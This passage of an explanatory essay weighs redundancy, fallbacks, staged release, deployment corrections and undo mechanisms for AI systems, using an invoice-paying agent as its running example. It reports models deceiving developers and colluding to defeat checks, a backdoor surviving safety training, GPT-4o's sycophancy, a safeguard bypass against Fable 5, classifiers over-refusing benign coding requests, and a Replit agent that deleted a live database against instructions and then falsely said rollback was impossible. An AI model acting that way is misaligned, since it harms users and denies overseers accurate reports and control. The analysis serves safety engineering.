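Suppose half of all invoices are scans and half are electronic files. Method A fails on 1.8% of scans and 0.2% of files, and method B fails on 0.2% of scans and 1.8% of files. Each fails on 1% of invoices overall. If their failures are independent within each type of invoice, both fail on 0.018 × 0.002, or 0.0036%, of invoices. This is about a third of the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all invoices.

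Such a good result is harder to get when most inputs are easy for every method. Suppose neither method ever fails on 80% of invoices. Of the rest, half are scans and half are handwritten. Method A fails on 9% of the scans and 1% of the handwritten invoices, and method B does the reverse. Both then fail on 0.018% of all invoices, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. But two programs built separately by method A would both fail on 0.082%, so using different methods prevents more than three-quarters of these joint failures. A company choosing between safeguards should care about how a diverse pair compares with a pair built by the same method.

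Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether such diversity is worthwhile. As Littlewood and colleagues recount, Airbus used differently written software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against errors in the requirements. The objection is a good one, since a mistake in the requirements can make every version fail at once. Each company did use more than one kind of processor.

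Testing safeguards on the same cases can also make them less diverse. If the company debugs two safeguards with the same set of forged invoices, both become more reliable, but the forgeries that one still misses may increasingly be ones the other misses too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

For AI, the two programs might be a model that does the work and another that checks it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to models that write software and models that look for flaws in it. Buying the checker from another vendor helps less than it seems to, because both vendors probably trained their models on much of the same public data, and the two models may also use the same tools and instructions. Ordinary code and mathematical proofs work differently from a language model, so they are better candidates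 for a second safeguard, but only for the errors they can detect. The register check, for example, cannot detect an invoice for goods that never arrived. A clerk can, but a clerk who reads the model's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer independent of the model.

Ghanem proposes a ratio for measuring the overlap:

ρ = share of the first model's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of errors from elsewhere that it misses

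Suppose the checker misses 6% of the invoice agent's mistakes but only 2% of the mistakes that testers planted. The ratio of the two rates, ρ, is then 3, and a company that relied on the 2% figure would expect only a third of the bad payments it actually gets. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. The planted mistakes should be about as hard to catch as the agent's own, or the ratio will partly reflect how obvious they were. Ghanem treats the claim that models from one family fail together across building, defending and testing software as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured all three together.

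### How many safeguards are ten safeguards worth?

Statisticians have a formula for the effective number of independent items in a group of n whose average correlation is r:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between the safeguards' failures is 0, ten safeguards count as ten independent ones. If r is 0.5, they count as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. The effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, so at this correlation adding more safeguards never brings it to 2.

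The formula is exact for averages. If the company averages fraud scores from ten equally variable models with a correlation of 0.5, the result fluctuates about as much as an average of 1.8 independent scores. But the formula underestimates the chance that every safeguard misses the same case. In the beta-factor example, the correlation between misses is about 0.1, so the formula counts the three safeguards as 2.5 independent ones. With a miss rate of 1% each, 2.5 independent safeguards would all miss one forgery in 100,000, but the true figure was one in 1,000.

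The effective number is therefore a reasonable guide to when adding more safeguards of the same kind has become pointless, but it is a bad basis for a claim about catastrophes. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single correlation figure could describe the problem, because the probability that programs fail together varies with the input.

### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

Developers seldom have enough data to estimate a correlation between techniques for making an AI system act as people intend. Dung and Mai tried to reason about it instead. They took seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions might defeat each one:

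- cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, or to accept a weaker model;
- capability: models become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps;
- deception: early in training, a model starts to pretend that it shares its developers' aims;
- collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people;
- emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas;
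- evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- generalisation: a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

The table summarises their ratings.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People's ratings steer the model | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
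| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates answers using written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | All except deception; cost is uncertain |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter the model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
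| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion are uncertain |
| Iterated amplification | People divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The techniques in the first three rows share nearly all their weaknesses, largely because developers apply them to models trained in the same way. A developer who used all three would have much less protection than three techniques with different weaknesses would give. An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which Dung and Mai cite, provides some support for this concern. They planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model, and the combination of RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks could still fail to remove it.

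Dung and Mai would often fund a technique with unusual weaknesses ahead of a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses. Simple arithmetic supports this preference. Suppose a developer has one safeguard that misses 1% of cases. Adding a second that also misses 1%, with half of those misses due to a cause it shares with the first, would leave about 0.5% of cases missed by both. Adding an independent safeguard that misses 10% would leave 0.1%.

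They recommend public money for Scientist AI, because companies in a race are unlikely to accept a weaker system. Scientist AI seems more tractable to them than iterated amplification, which needs a great deal of human work. They want leading companies to study whether debate can fit into current training methods, with representation engineering as an additional layer. They combine the two because, on their ratings, generalisation is the only condition that may defeat both. They also call for more work on generalisation, which threatens every technique in the table except Scientist AI, and for political action to make developers more willing to pay for safety.

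The recommendation to combine debate with representation engineering depends on deception and collusion not occurring together. Deception may defeat representation engineering, and collusion may defeat debate, so a group of models that deceived their developers and colluded could defeat both safeguards. Models inclined to do one might well be inclined to do the other.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and parts of it are unsettled. For instance, their table does not count deception or collusion as risks for iterated amplification, but in the text they warn that AIs working on separate parts of a task might deceive or collude. The ratings also show only that a technique might fail in some condition, not how likely the condition is or how often two techniques would fail in it together. They are good reasons to investigate a combination of techniques, but a developer could not use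 them to justify a release.

### What identical copies protect against

Some guidance recommends running identical AI components side by side. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern catalogued by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, advises developers to run several copies and accept a result only if the copies agree. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) recommends running identical or functionally equivalent components in parallel, with a backup that takes over when the main one fails.

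Identical copies protect well against faults that affect one copy at a time. If a server crashes, a chip fails or an attacker takes over one machine, another copy can continue. CSIRO's examples include Tesla's two chips, which must agree on a decision, and Waymo's duplicated braking and steering. Copies also catch some of the random variation in a model's answers, as running the invoice agent five times does.

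Identical copies can even catch some software faults. Littlewood and colleagues report that in one family of commercial computers, which ran two copies of the same software on separate machines, the second copy tolerated 82% of failures caused by software. Many of those failures occurred only when the operating system and other programs were in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in that state at the same time.

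CSIRO also offers the pattern as a way to deal with unforeseen data and unethical decisions. For those problems, agreement between copies is weak evidence that they are right, because whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. Tukur and colleagues say that redundancy reduces bias in the choice of algorithm, among other problems. Components with different designs might reduce it, but identical copies all have the same bias. The Gradient Institute (2026) calls the wider danger "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on one underlying model agree with each other and people mistake the agreement for confirmation.

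Both sets of guidance also recommend using different models for the same task, CSIRO in its *Multi-Model Decision-Maker* pattern and Tukur and colleagues in a separate guideline on consensus between models. A second copy of the invoice agent can keep the service running through a hardware fault, but a company worried about misread invoices should spend the money on a different kind of check.

A cheaper option is to give identical copies slightly different inputs. The second copy of the invoice agent could work from a fresh scan, or from the supplier's electronic file instead of the printed page. Ammann and Knight tried this with conventional programs in 1988. They slightly changed inputs that had caused a failure, then ran the program again. Depending on the fault, it failed again from 0% to 99% of the time, so a company would have to test the method on the kinds of mistake its own agent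 makes.

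## The case for fallbacks and reversal

Anyone who adds another safeguard has to choose which mistakes it should catch. People who favour fallbacks and reversal expect some of those choices to be wrong, because nobody can list every situation an AI system will face, so they would put more of the effort into noticing problems early, stopping safely and undoing the damage.

The best argument for this view is that one prepared response can deal with faults that have many different causes. Whatever made the invoice agent pay the wrong sums, the company would stop it, pass the invoices to the clerk and try to get the money back. If a fault costs a steady amount each day, then

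total loss = loss per day × (days to notice the fault + days to stop it)

A fault that costs €1,000 a day and runs for 30 days costs €30,000. If the company notices and stops the fault within a day, it loses €1,000, whatever the cause. To save as much through prevention, the company would have to prevent 29 of every 30 such faults, including those nobody had thought of.

The formula assumes that somebody notices the problem and that the loss builds up gradually. A leaked customer file, however, may do most of its harm in the first minute.

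### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the Simplex architecture. This design lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify, as long as a simpler one that they can verify is ready to take over.

Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two programs that sort lists. Engineers have proved the slow one correct, but the fast one is too complex to verify. The fast program runs first. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, and Sha notes that it would be even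 if a person replaced the fast program.

Sorting is an easy case because checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. An engineer often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to ask only whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. The process then has four steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out which states the system could reach before the next check.
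3. If the simple controller could bring the system to safety from all of those states, the command goes ahead.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years, and the normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the second controller can handle. Boeing decided against having separate teams write the 777's software, but it did give the aircraft this simpler controller to fall back on. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, Foo reports Sha's view that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity.

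The simple controller only has to keep the system safe, and the complex one can be almost anything. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a review of such designs, mentions human pilots and neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to machines that use large general-purpose models, and stresses that the two controllers need not have the same capabilities.

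Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switch, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed possible. Faults they did not anticipate can still cause failures. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers depend on one operating system and it crashes, neither may be able to act. Sha and his colleagues therefore worked on building the simple controller directly into a chip.

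Proving the simple controller safe in advance can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

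### Why the switch must come early

A fallback can take over too late to keep a system safe, even if the system has not yet broken a safety rule. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the simple fallback controller can also prevent violations from then on.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and its simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v² ÷ 2b, where v is its speed and b its braking rate, which gives 400 ÷ 10, or 40 metres. If the car is still travelling at that speed 30 metres from the lorry, the controller can no longer brake in time to avoid a collision.

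Switching at exactly 40 metres would also be too late, because the monitor checks only at intervals. If it checks every half second, and the complex controller might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car could cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 44.1 metres to stop. The simple controller must therefore take over if the gap at any check is less than 10.25 + 44.1, or about 54 metres.

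The extra 14 metres are a safety margin, which engineers can calculate because they know how cars move. A common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the set of recoverable states by an amount based on how fast the system can change and how long it runs between checks. The margin can be too small if the assumptions behind it are wrong. If a wet road cuts the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 67 metres to stop even without accelerating, so a monitor set for a dry road will switch too late.

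The switch from the invoice agent to a clerk also has to come early. Suppose the bank sends the company's payments at 4 p.m. and the clerk needs three hours to check them. An alarm at 3.30 p.m. leaves too little time, so the clerk has to hold them all, including a payment to a small contractor who needs the money that day. An alarm by 1 p.m. would let the clerk remove the bad payments and release the rest.

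But no equation shows how close the agent is to making a wrong payment. The company can use Sha's method fully only where a few lines of code can check the result, as the register check does for account numbers. For other errors, it can copy the structure of Simplex but not its guarantee, because it has to watch for symptoms such as an unusual total or a rise in complaints.

A monitor can also look for anything unfamiliar, but it can miss some of what it should catch. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a neural network learns to represent only the features it needed in training. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar kinds in some other way, the network may represent it as a familiar one, and the monitor will not flag it. Engineers can test the monitor on objects they kept out of the training data, but they cannot check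 before deployment whether the new objects it later encounters will resemble those.

### What the system switches to

Engineers of automated vehicles call the end point of a fallback a minimal risk condition. SAE International, which sets standards for the vehicle industry, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In SAE's scheme, a car at Level 3 may rely on a driver who is ready to take over, while a car at Level 4 must be able to reach this condition by itself, for example by stopping in its lane or pulling over to the hard shoulder.

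"Minimal" is a relative term, since a car that has stopped in a motorway lane is still in danger. The manoeuvre can also do harm if the car has misunderstood its situation. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. Stopping may also cause harm when hundreds of cars do it, even if each stop would be harmless on its own, as a later blackout in the same city showed.

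Handing over to a person takes time. The UN's regulation on automated lane keeping generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins an emergency manoeuvre. A clerk taking over from an AI agent that pays invoices can respond more slowly but needs more information, such as which invoices the agent has already paid and why it stopped. People can also lose skill at a job they seldom do.

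Another model can take over at once and handle any number of cases. But it may share the fault, especially if it is an earlier version of the same model. A company that relies on an older version should periodically test it on the current tools and invoices, because both may have changed since it was last used.

### Staged release

Basic probability shows how many uses a staged release needs before a surprise is likely to appear. If a fault occurs independently in a share p of sessions, the chance that n sessions all pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that figure can be no more than 5%, so

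n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A fault that occurs once in 50,000 sessions therefore takes about 150,000 sessions to find.

A developer with 10 million sessions a day can give the new version to 1% of them and reach 150,000 sessions in a day and a half. By then, a fault that affects one session in 50,000 will have occurred about three times, whereas a full release would have produced it 200 times a day. At the same pace, a one-in-a-million fault would take a month to occur about three times. A company that pays forty invoices a day would need more than ten years to process 150,000, so it has to rely on its supplier to find rare faults.

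The calculation also assumes that someone recognises the fault when it occurs. If the developer learns of only a share q of occurrences, the number of sessions needed rises to about 3 ÷ (p × q). If one affected user in twenty complains, the developer needs 3 million sessions instead of 150,000, and even then a single complaint may not stand out from the others.

Harms that make a common problem slightly more common are even harder to detect. Suppose 1% of sessions normally end in a complaint and the new version raises this to 1.1%. By a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting the change requires about 16 × r(1 − r) ÷ d² sessions in each of two groups, where r is the normal rate and d is the change. Here that is about 160,000 sessions with the new version and as many with the old. After a full release, there would be 10,000 extra complaints a day.

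A short release stage can miss slow harms, however many sessions it includes. If a chatbot makes some people dependent on it over six weeks, a two-week stage will not reveal this. Early users may also differ from later ones, and a criminal who finds a weakness during the first stage has good reason to wait for the full release before exploiting it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in unusual detail.

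OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

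A bigger trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so more users would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Expanding a staged release to more users makes a fault easier to detect only if the developer's metrics count it as a fault.

The reversal went fairly well, and the whole episode lasted about five days. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, completed it on Friday and spent the next two days watching early use. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users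 got the old version back first and paying users got it later on 29 April.

This supports the view that monitoring and reversal can catch what testing misses, but the circumstances were favourable. The fault was conspicuous, OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, and it had a recent version that worked better. Even so, reversal came too late for some conversations. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which someone testing ChatGPT pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and it replied with praise for hunger. Users in real distress may have received similar answers, which OpenAI could not withdraw.

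OpenAI has since said it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. It also planned an optional trial phase before some releases, in which volunteers could comment.

### Corrections short of a shutdown

Restoring an earlier version is one of many possible responses. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe a range of responses for developers of the most capable models. They argue that some dangers will appear only after release, partly because tests miss them and partly because people find ways to make a released model more capable. The table lists their five types of correction and adds an example of each for a supplier of invoice agents.

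| Correction | What the developer can do | Example for an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block some users, or keep access only for an approved list | Cut off a customer whose account thieves have taken over |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Allow at most twenty payments an hour |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter outputs, reset sessions, limit the model's autonomy | Let the agent draft payments but not make them |
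| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, or restrict access to tools | Bar the agent from paying new suppliers |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, switch it off or delete it | Return all invoices to the clerks |

Developers can combine these measures. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer raises users' hourly prompt limit, and people use the model to build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then spends several months tracing the culprits before raising the limit again.

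Before a correction is needed, a developer needs to decide what evidence will trigger one and who may order it, and to agree with customers on what they will use in the meantime, such as an older model, ordinary software or people. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that corrections depend on continuous logging and monitoring. Some responses should be automatic because a human decision would be too slow, but others need judgement because preset thresholds will not cover every case. As one way to share the authority to stop, O'Brien and colleagues also point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line could pull a cord to pause production.

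Shutdown is the most reliable correction and often the most harmful. It can break every product that customers have built on the model, and in some industries people could die as a result. It also sends customers to competitors. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few people depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more products rely on them. They propose regulation, industry standards and financial incentives as remedies. A developer that can restrict one feature will probably act sooner than one that can only switch everything off, so more precise corrections also matter.

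### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners that day. It withdrew both models three days later.

On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic suspended the models for all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

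According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later attributed the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said several less capable models could do the same, and it objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow bypass. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it backed its claim about the other models with repeatable tests of named models, including some from competitors.

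Users still had Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but a business could not always switch to one immediately. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider first whether their internal policies, promises to customers, data restrictions or validation procedures required a further review. A company that had completed those checks before June would have lost much less time.

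The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned the next day, after a suspension of about 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Opus 4.8, which had replaced Fable 5 during the suspension, thus became its permanent fallback. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably benign, which it calls a safety margin.

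The case shows that a developer can withdraw a widely used model within days of its release. Anthropic lacked a more precise correction, such as a working nationality check, that could have kept the model available to Americans. Customers could not have tested for the cause, and a second supplier might not have fully solved their problem. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

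### Undo for agents

To make an agent's actions reversible, engineers have borrowed three methods from databases.

An undo log records how things stood before each change. If the invoice agent overwrites a supplier's address, the company can look up the old one and put it back. A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as requesting a refund after a wrong payment. It may not fully undo the mistake, because the bank may keep its fee or the recipient may refuse. With delayed commitment, the agent prepares an action that takes effect only at a set time or once someone approves it. The company might hold every payment until 4 p.m., which makes payments easy to cancel but slows urgent ones. The delay protects the company only if a person or some other check reviews the payments before they go out.

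Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built GoEX, an early system that lets a language model act first and a person check afterwards, provided that the person can undo the action or knows that the damage is limited. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to read the code that will carry it out.

For databases, GoEX offers two ways to undo an action. In the first, the model writes a command to reverse its action. The system tries the action and the reversal on a small imitation database and shows the user whether the reversal worked. This is fast and lets other people keep using the database, but the model may get the reversal wrong. In the second, the system holds the database transaction open until the user confirms it, and rolls everything back if the user doesn't. This guarantees that the action can be undone before it is confirmed, but makes the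 database slower. For files, GoEX can use Git, a standard tool for tracking versions.

Actions in other companies' software are harder to undo. GoEX keeps a table of actions and their opposites and asks the model to suggest an opposite when the table has none. It then records whether the suggestion worked, so the model should be "wrong at most once" for each new action. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and forbid any action not in it. Even simple pairs, such as sending and deleting a message, can mislead, because a delete command may also specify how many messages to remove.

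When an action cannot be undone, Patil and colleagues rely on what they call damage confinement. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it, and an agent asked to send a chat message gets no access to the user's bank account. Their prototype decided which access to grant by searching the user's request for service names, a method too crude for serious use.

Later systems have made undo part of how an agent plans. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) pairs the steps of a task with compensating actions, so that several agents can back out of a shared plan that fails halfway. It takes the idea from *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), a paper on long database transactions. *STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to repair faults in cloud systems. If a repair makes the system worse, the agents undo it and try something else. This works because the health of a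 cloud system can be measured. An agent that pays an invoice to the wrong supplier may have no similar measure to reveal the mistake.

An incident at Replit shows why a rollback should not depend on the agent whose actions it reverses. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin might never have tried one if he had believed the report, but he did try and recovered the data. The rollback worked because the agent did not control it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

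### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of these precautions for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, disregard, override or reverse its output. Those people must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For some systems an abrupt stop is itself dangerous, so their providers have to work out an equivalent of the minimal risk condition.

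Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. The Act requires a means of stopping the system but makes backup plans optional, so a hospital could buy a compliant system and have nothing to use in its place when someone stops it.

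Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

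### What nobody can reverse

A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone may have a copy, and the developer cannot restrict, correct or recall those copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable. Stolen weights are also beyond the developer's control, so a developer that relies on reversal has to keep its weights secure.

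Disclosed information is just as hard to recover. A company can delete an email from its own server but not from the recipient's memory. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about a model that explains how to design a new pathogen. The damage may be done once the text reaches the user, so they want an automatic filter to act before then. Physical harm is the clearest case, since a court can award compensation to an injured pedestrian but cannot undo the injury.

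Actions that are reversible at first can also become irreversible. If the agent enters a wrong price in the company's records, the clerk can correct it that afternoon. Three months later, the company may have sent out quotations, signed contracts and paid taxes based on that price. Patil and colleagues similarly point out that delayed feedback lets further changes build up on an error before anyone finds it.

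A company can sort an agent's actions by how long they remain reversible. The agent can draft payments automatically, since no money moves until someone sends them. A payment to a known supplier can go out after a short delay. The company may never recover a payment to a new account abroad, so something other than the agent needs to check it first. For actions like this, the company has to rely on margins and safeguards instead of reversal.

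In some settings even a good fallback may be the wrong choice. O'Brien and colleagues concede that relying on fallbacks can be riskier than limiting the role of AI in the first place, and give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as their example.

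## The case for simpler systems and narrower use

Some people would limit AI's role in jobs far more ordinary than launching nuclear weapons. They distrust added safeguards because each one is another part that can fail. They would rather remove the hazard, loosen the connections between systems, or not use AI. At the company with the invoice agent, they would remove the agent's access to the bank before buying a second model to monitor its payments.

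Removing a hazard works even if nobody notices that anything is wrong. An agent without access to the bank account cannot pay a thief, even if the invoice is of a kind nobody tested, the supplier has replaced the model, or the clerk is on holiday. Advocates of simpler systems also argue that protective devices cause accidents of their own.

### Normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, which leaves little time to work out what is happening. Perrow called these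 accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

He had already described Three Mile Island in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. The same valve had failed before, when operators had no easy way to tell whether it was open, so the plant had added an indicator. But the indicator showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, so during the accident it read "closed" while the valve was open. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. They cut back the emergency cooling because they feared overfilling another part of the system, a fear that some of the manufacturer's experts shared. They also had very little time, because the steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other designs.

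*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) recounts another of Perrow's cases. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Protective devices add complexity, and a rough measure of it is the number of pairs of parts that might affect each other. A system of n parts has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 such pairs. The invoice agent, the accounting software, the supplier register, the email server and the link to the bank make 5 parts and 10 pairs. Adding a monitoring model, an alarm and an automatic rollback would bring the total to 8 parts and 28 pairs. Most of those pairs will never cause trouble, but somebody has to check them to find out. If the company split the eight parts into two groups of four with a single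 link between them, it would have only 13 pairs to check (6 + 6 + 1).

It is less clear how many real accidents are normal in Perrow's sense. MIT Technology Review's review of the book's new edition, *Normal Accidents* (2000), treated the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl as confirmation of his warnings. But Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, blamed both on management failures, and counted an accident as normal only if everyone had tried very hard to be safe. That leaves fewer examples to support the claim that some accidents are unavoidable. His advice to reduce complexity and coupling is less affected, because he thought they had also contributed to the badly managed disasters.

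### How redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and described three ways redundancy can backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of his argument.

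The first is that an extra part can cause a failure that disables all the others, as when an aircraft engine explodes. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives an example with simple numbers. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Otherwise the aircraft can fly as long as one engine works. If p is the chance that an engine fails, c the share of failures that are explosions and n the number of engines, and the engines fail independently, then

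chance of disaster = 1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ + (p(1 − c))ⁿ

The first part, 1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ, is the chance that at least one engine explodes. The last term is the chance that all the engines stop without an explosion.

| Engines | An engine explodes | All stop without an explosion | Any disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

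Two engines are safest in this example, and Boeing reached the same conclusion for its 777 using very different probabilities. But if only one in a hundred engine failures were an explosion, three engines would be about three times as safe as two. The case against adding a part therefore depends on how often that part does serious harm.

How much risk a safeguard adds to an AI system depends largely on what the safeguard can do. A monitor that can only block payments may delay an honest supplier's payment. An agent that can edit the supplier register to correct suspicious account numbers may corrupt the whole register, and each additional agent with that power increases the risk.

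Sagan's second mechanism is "social shirking", in which people shift responsibility to one another. Guards, unlike engines, are aware of each other, so each may relax, believing another will stay alert. Two clerks who both sign off payments could do the same.

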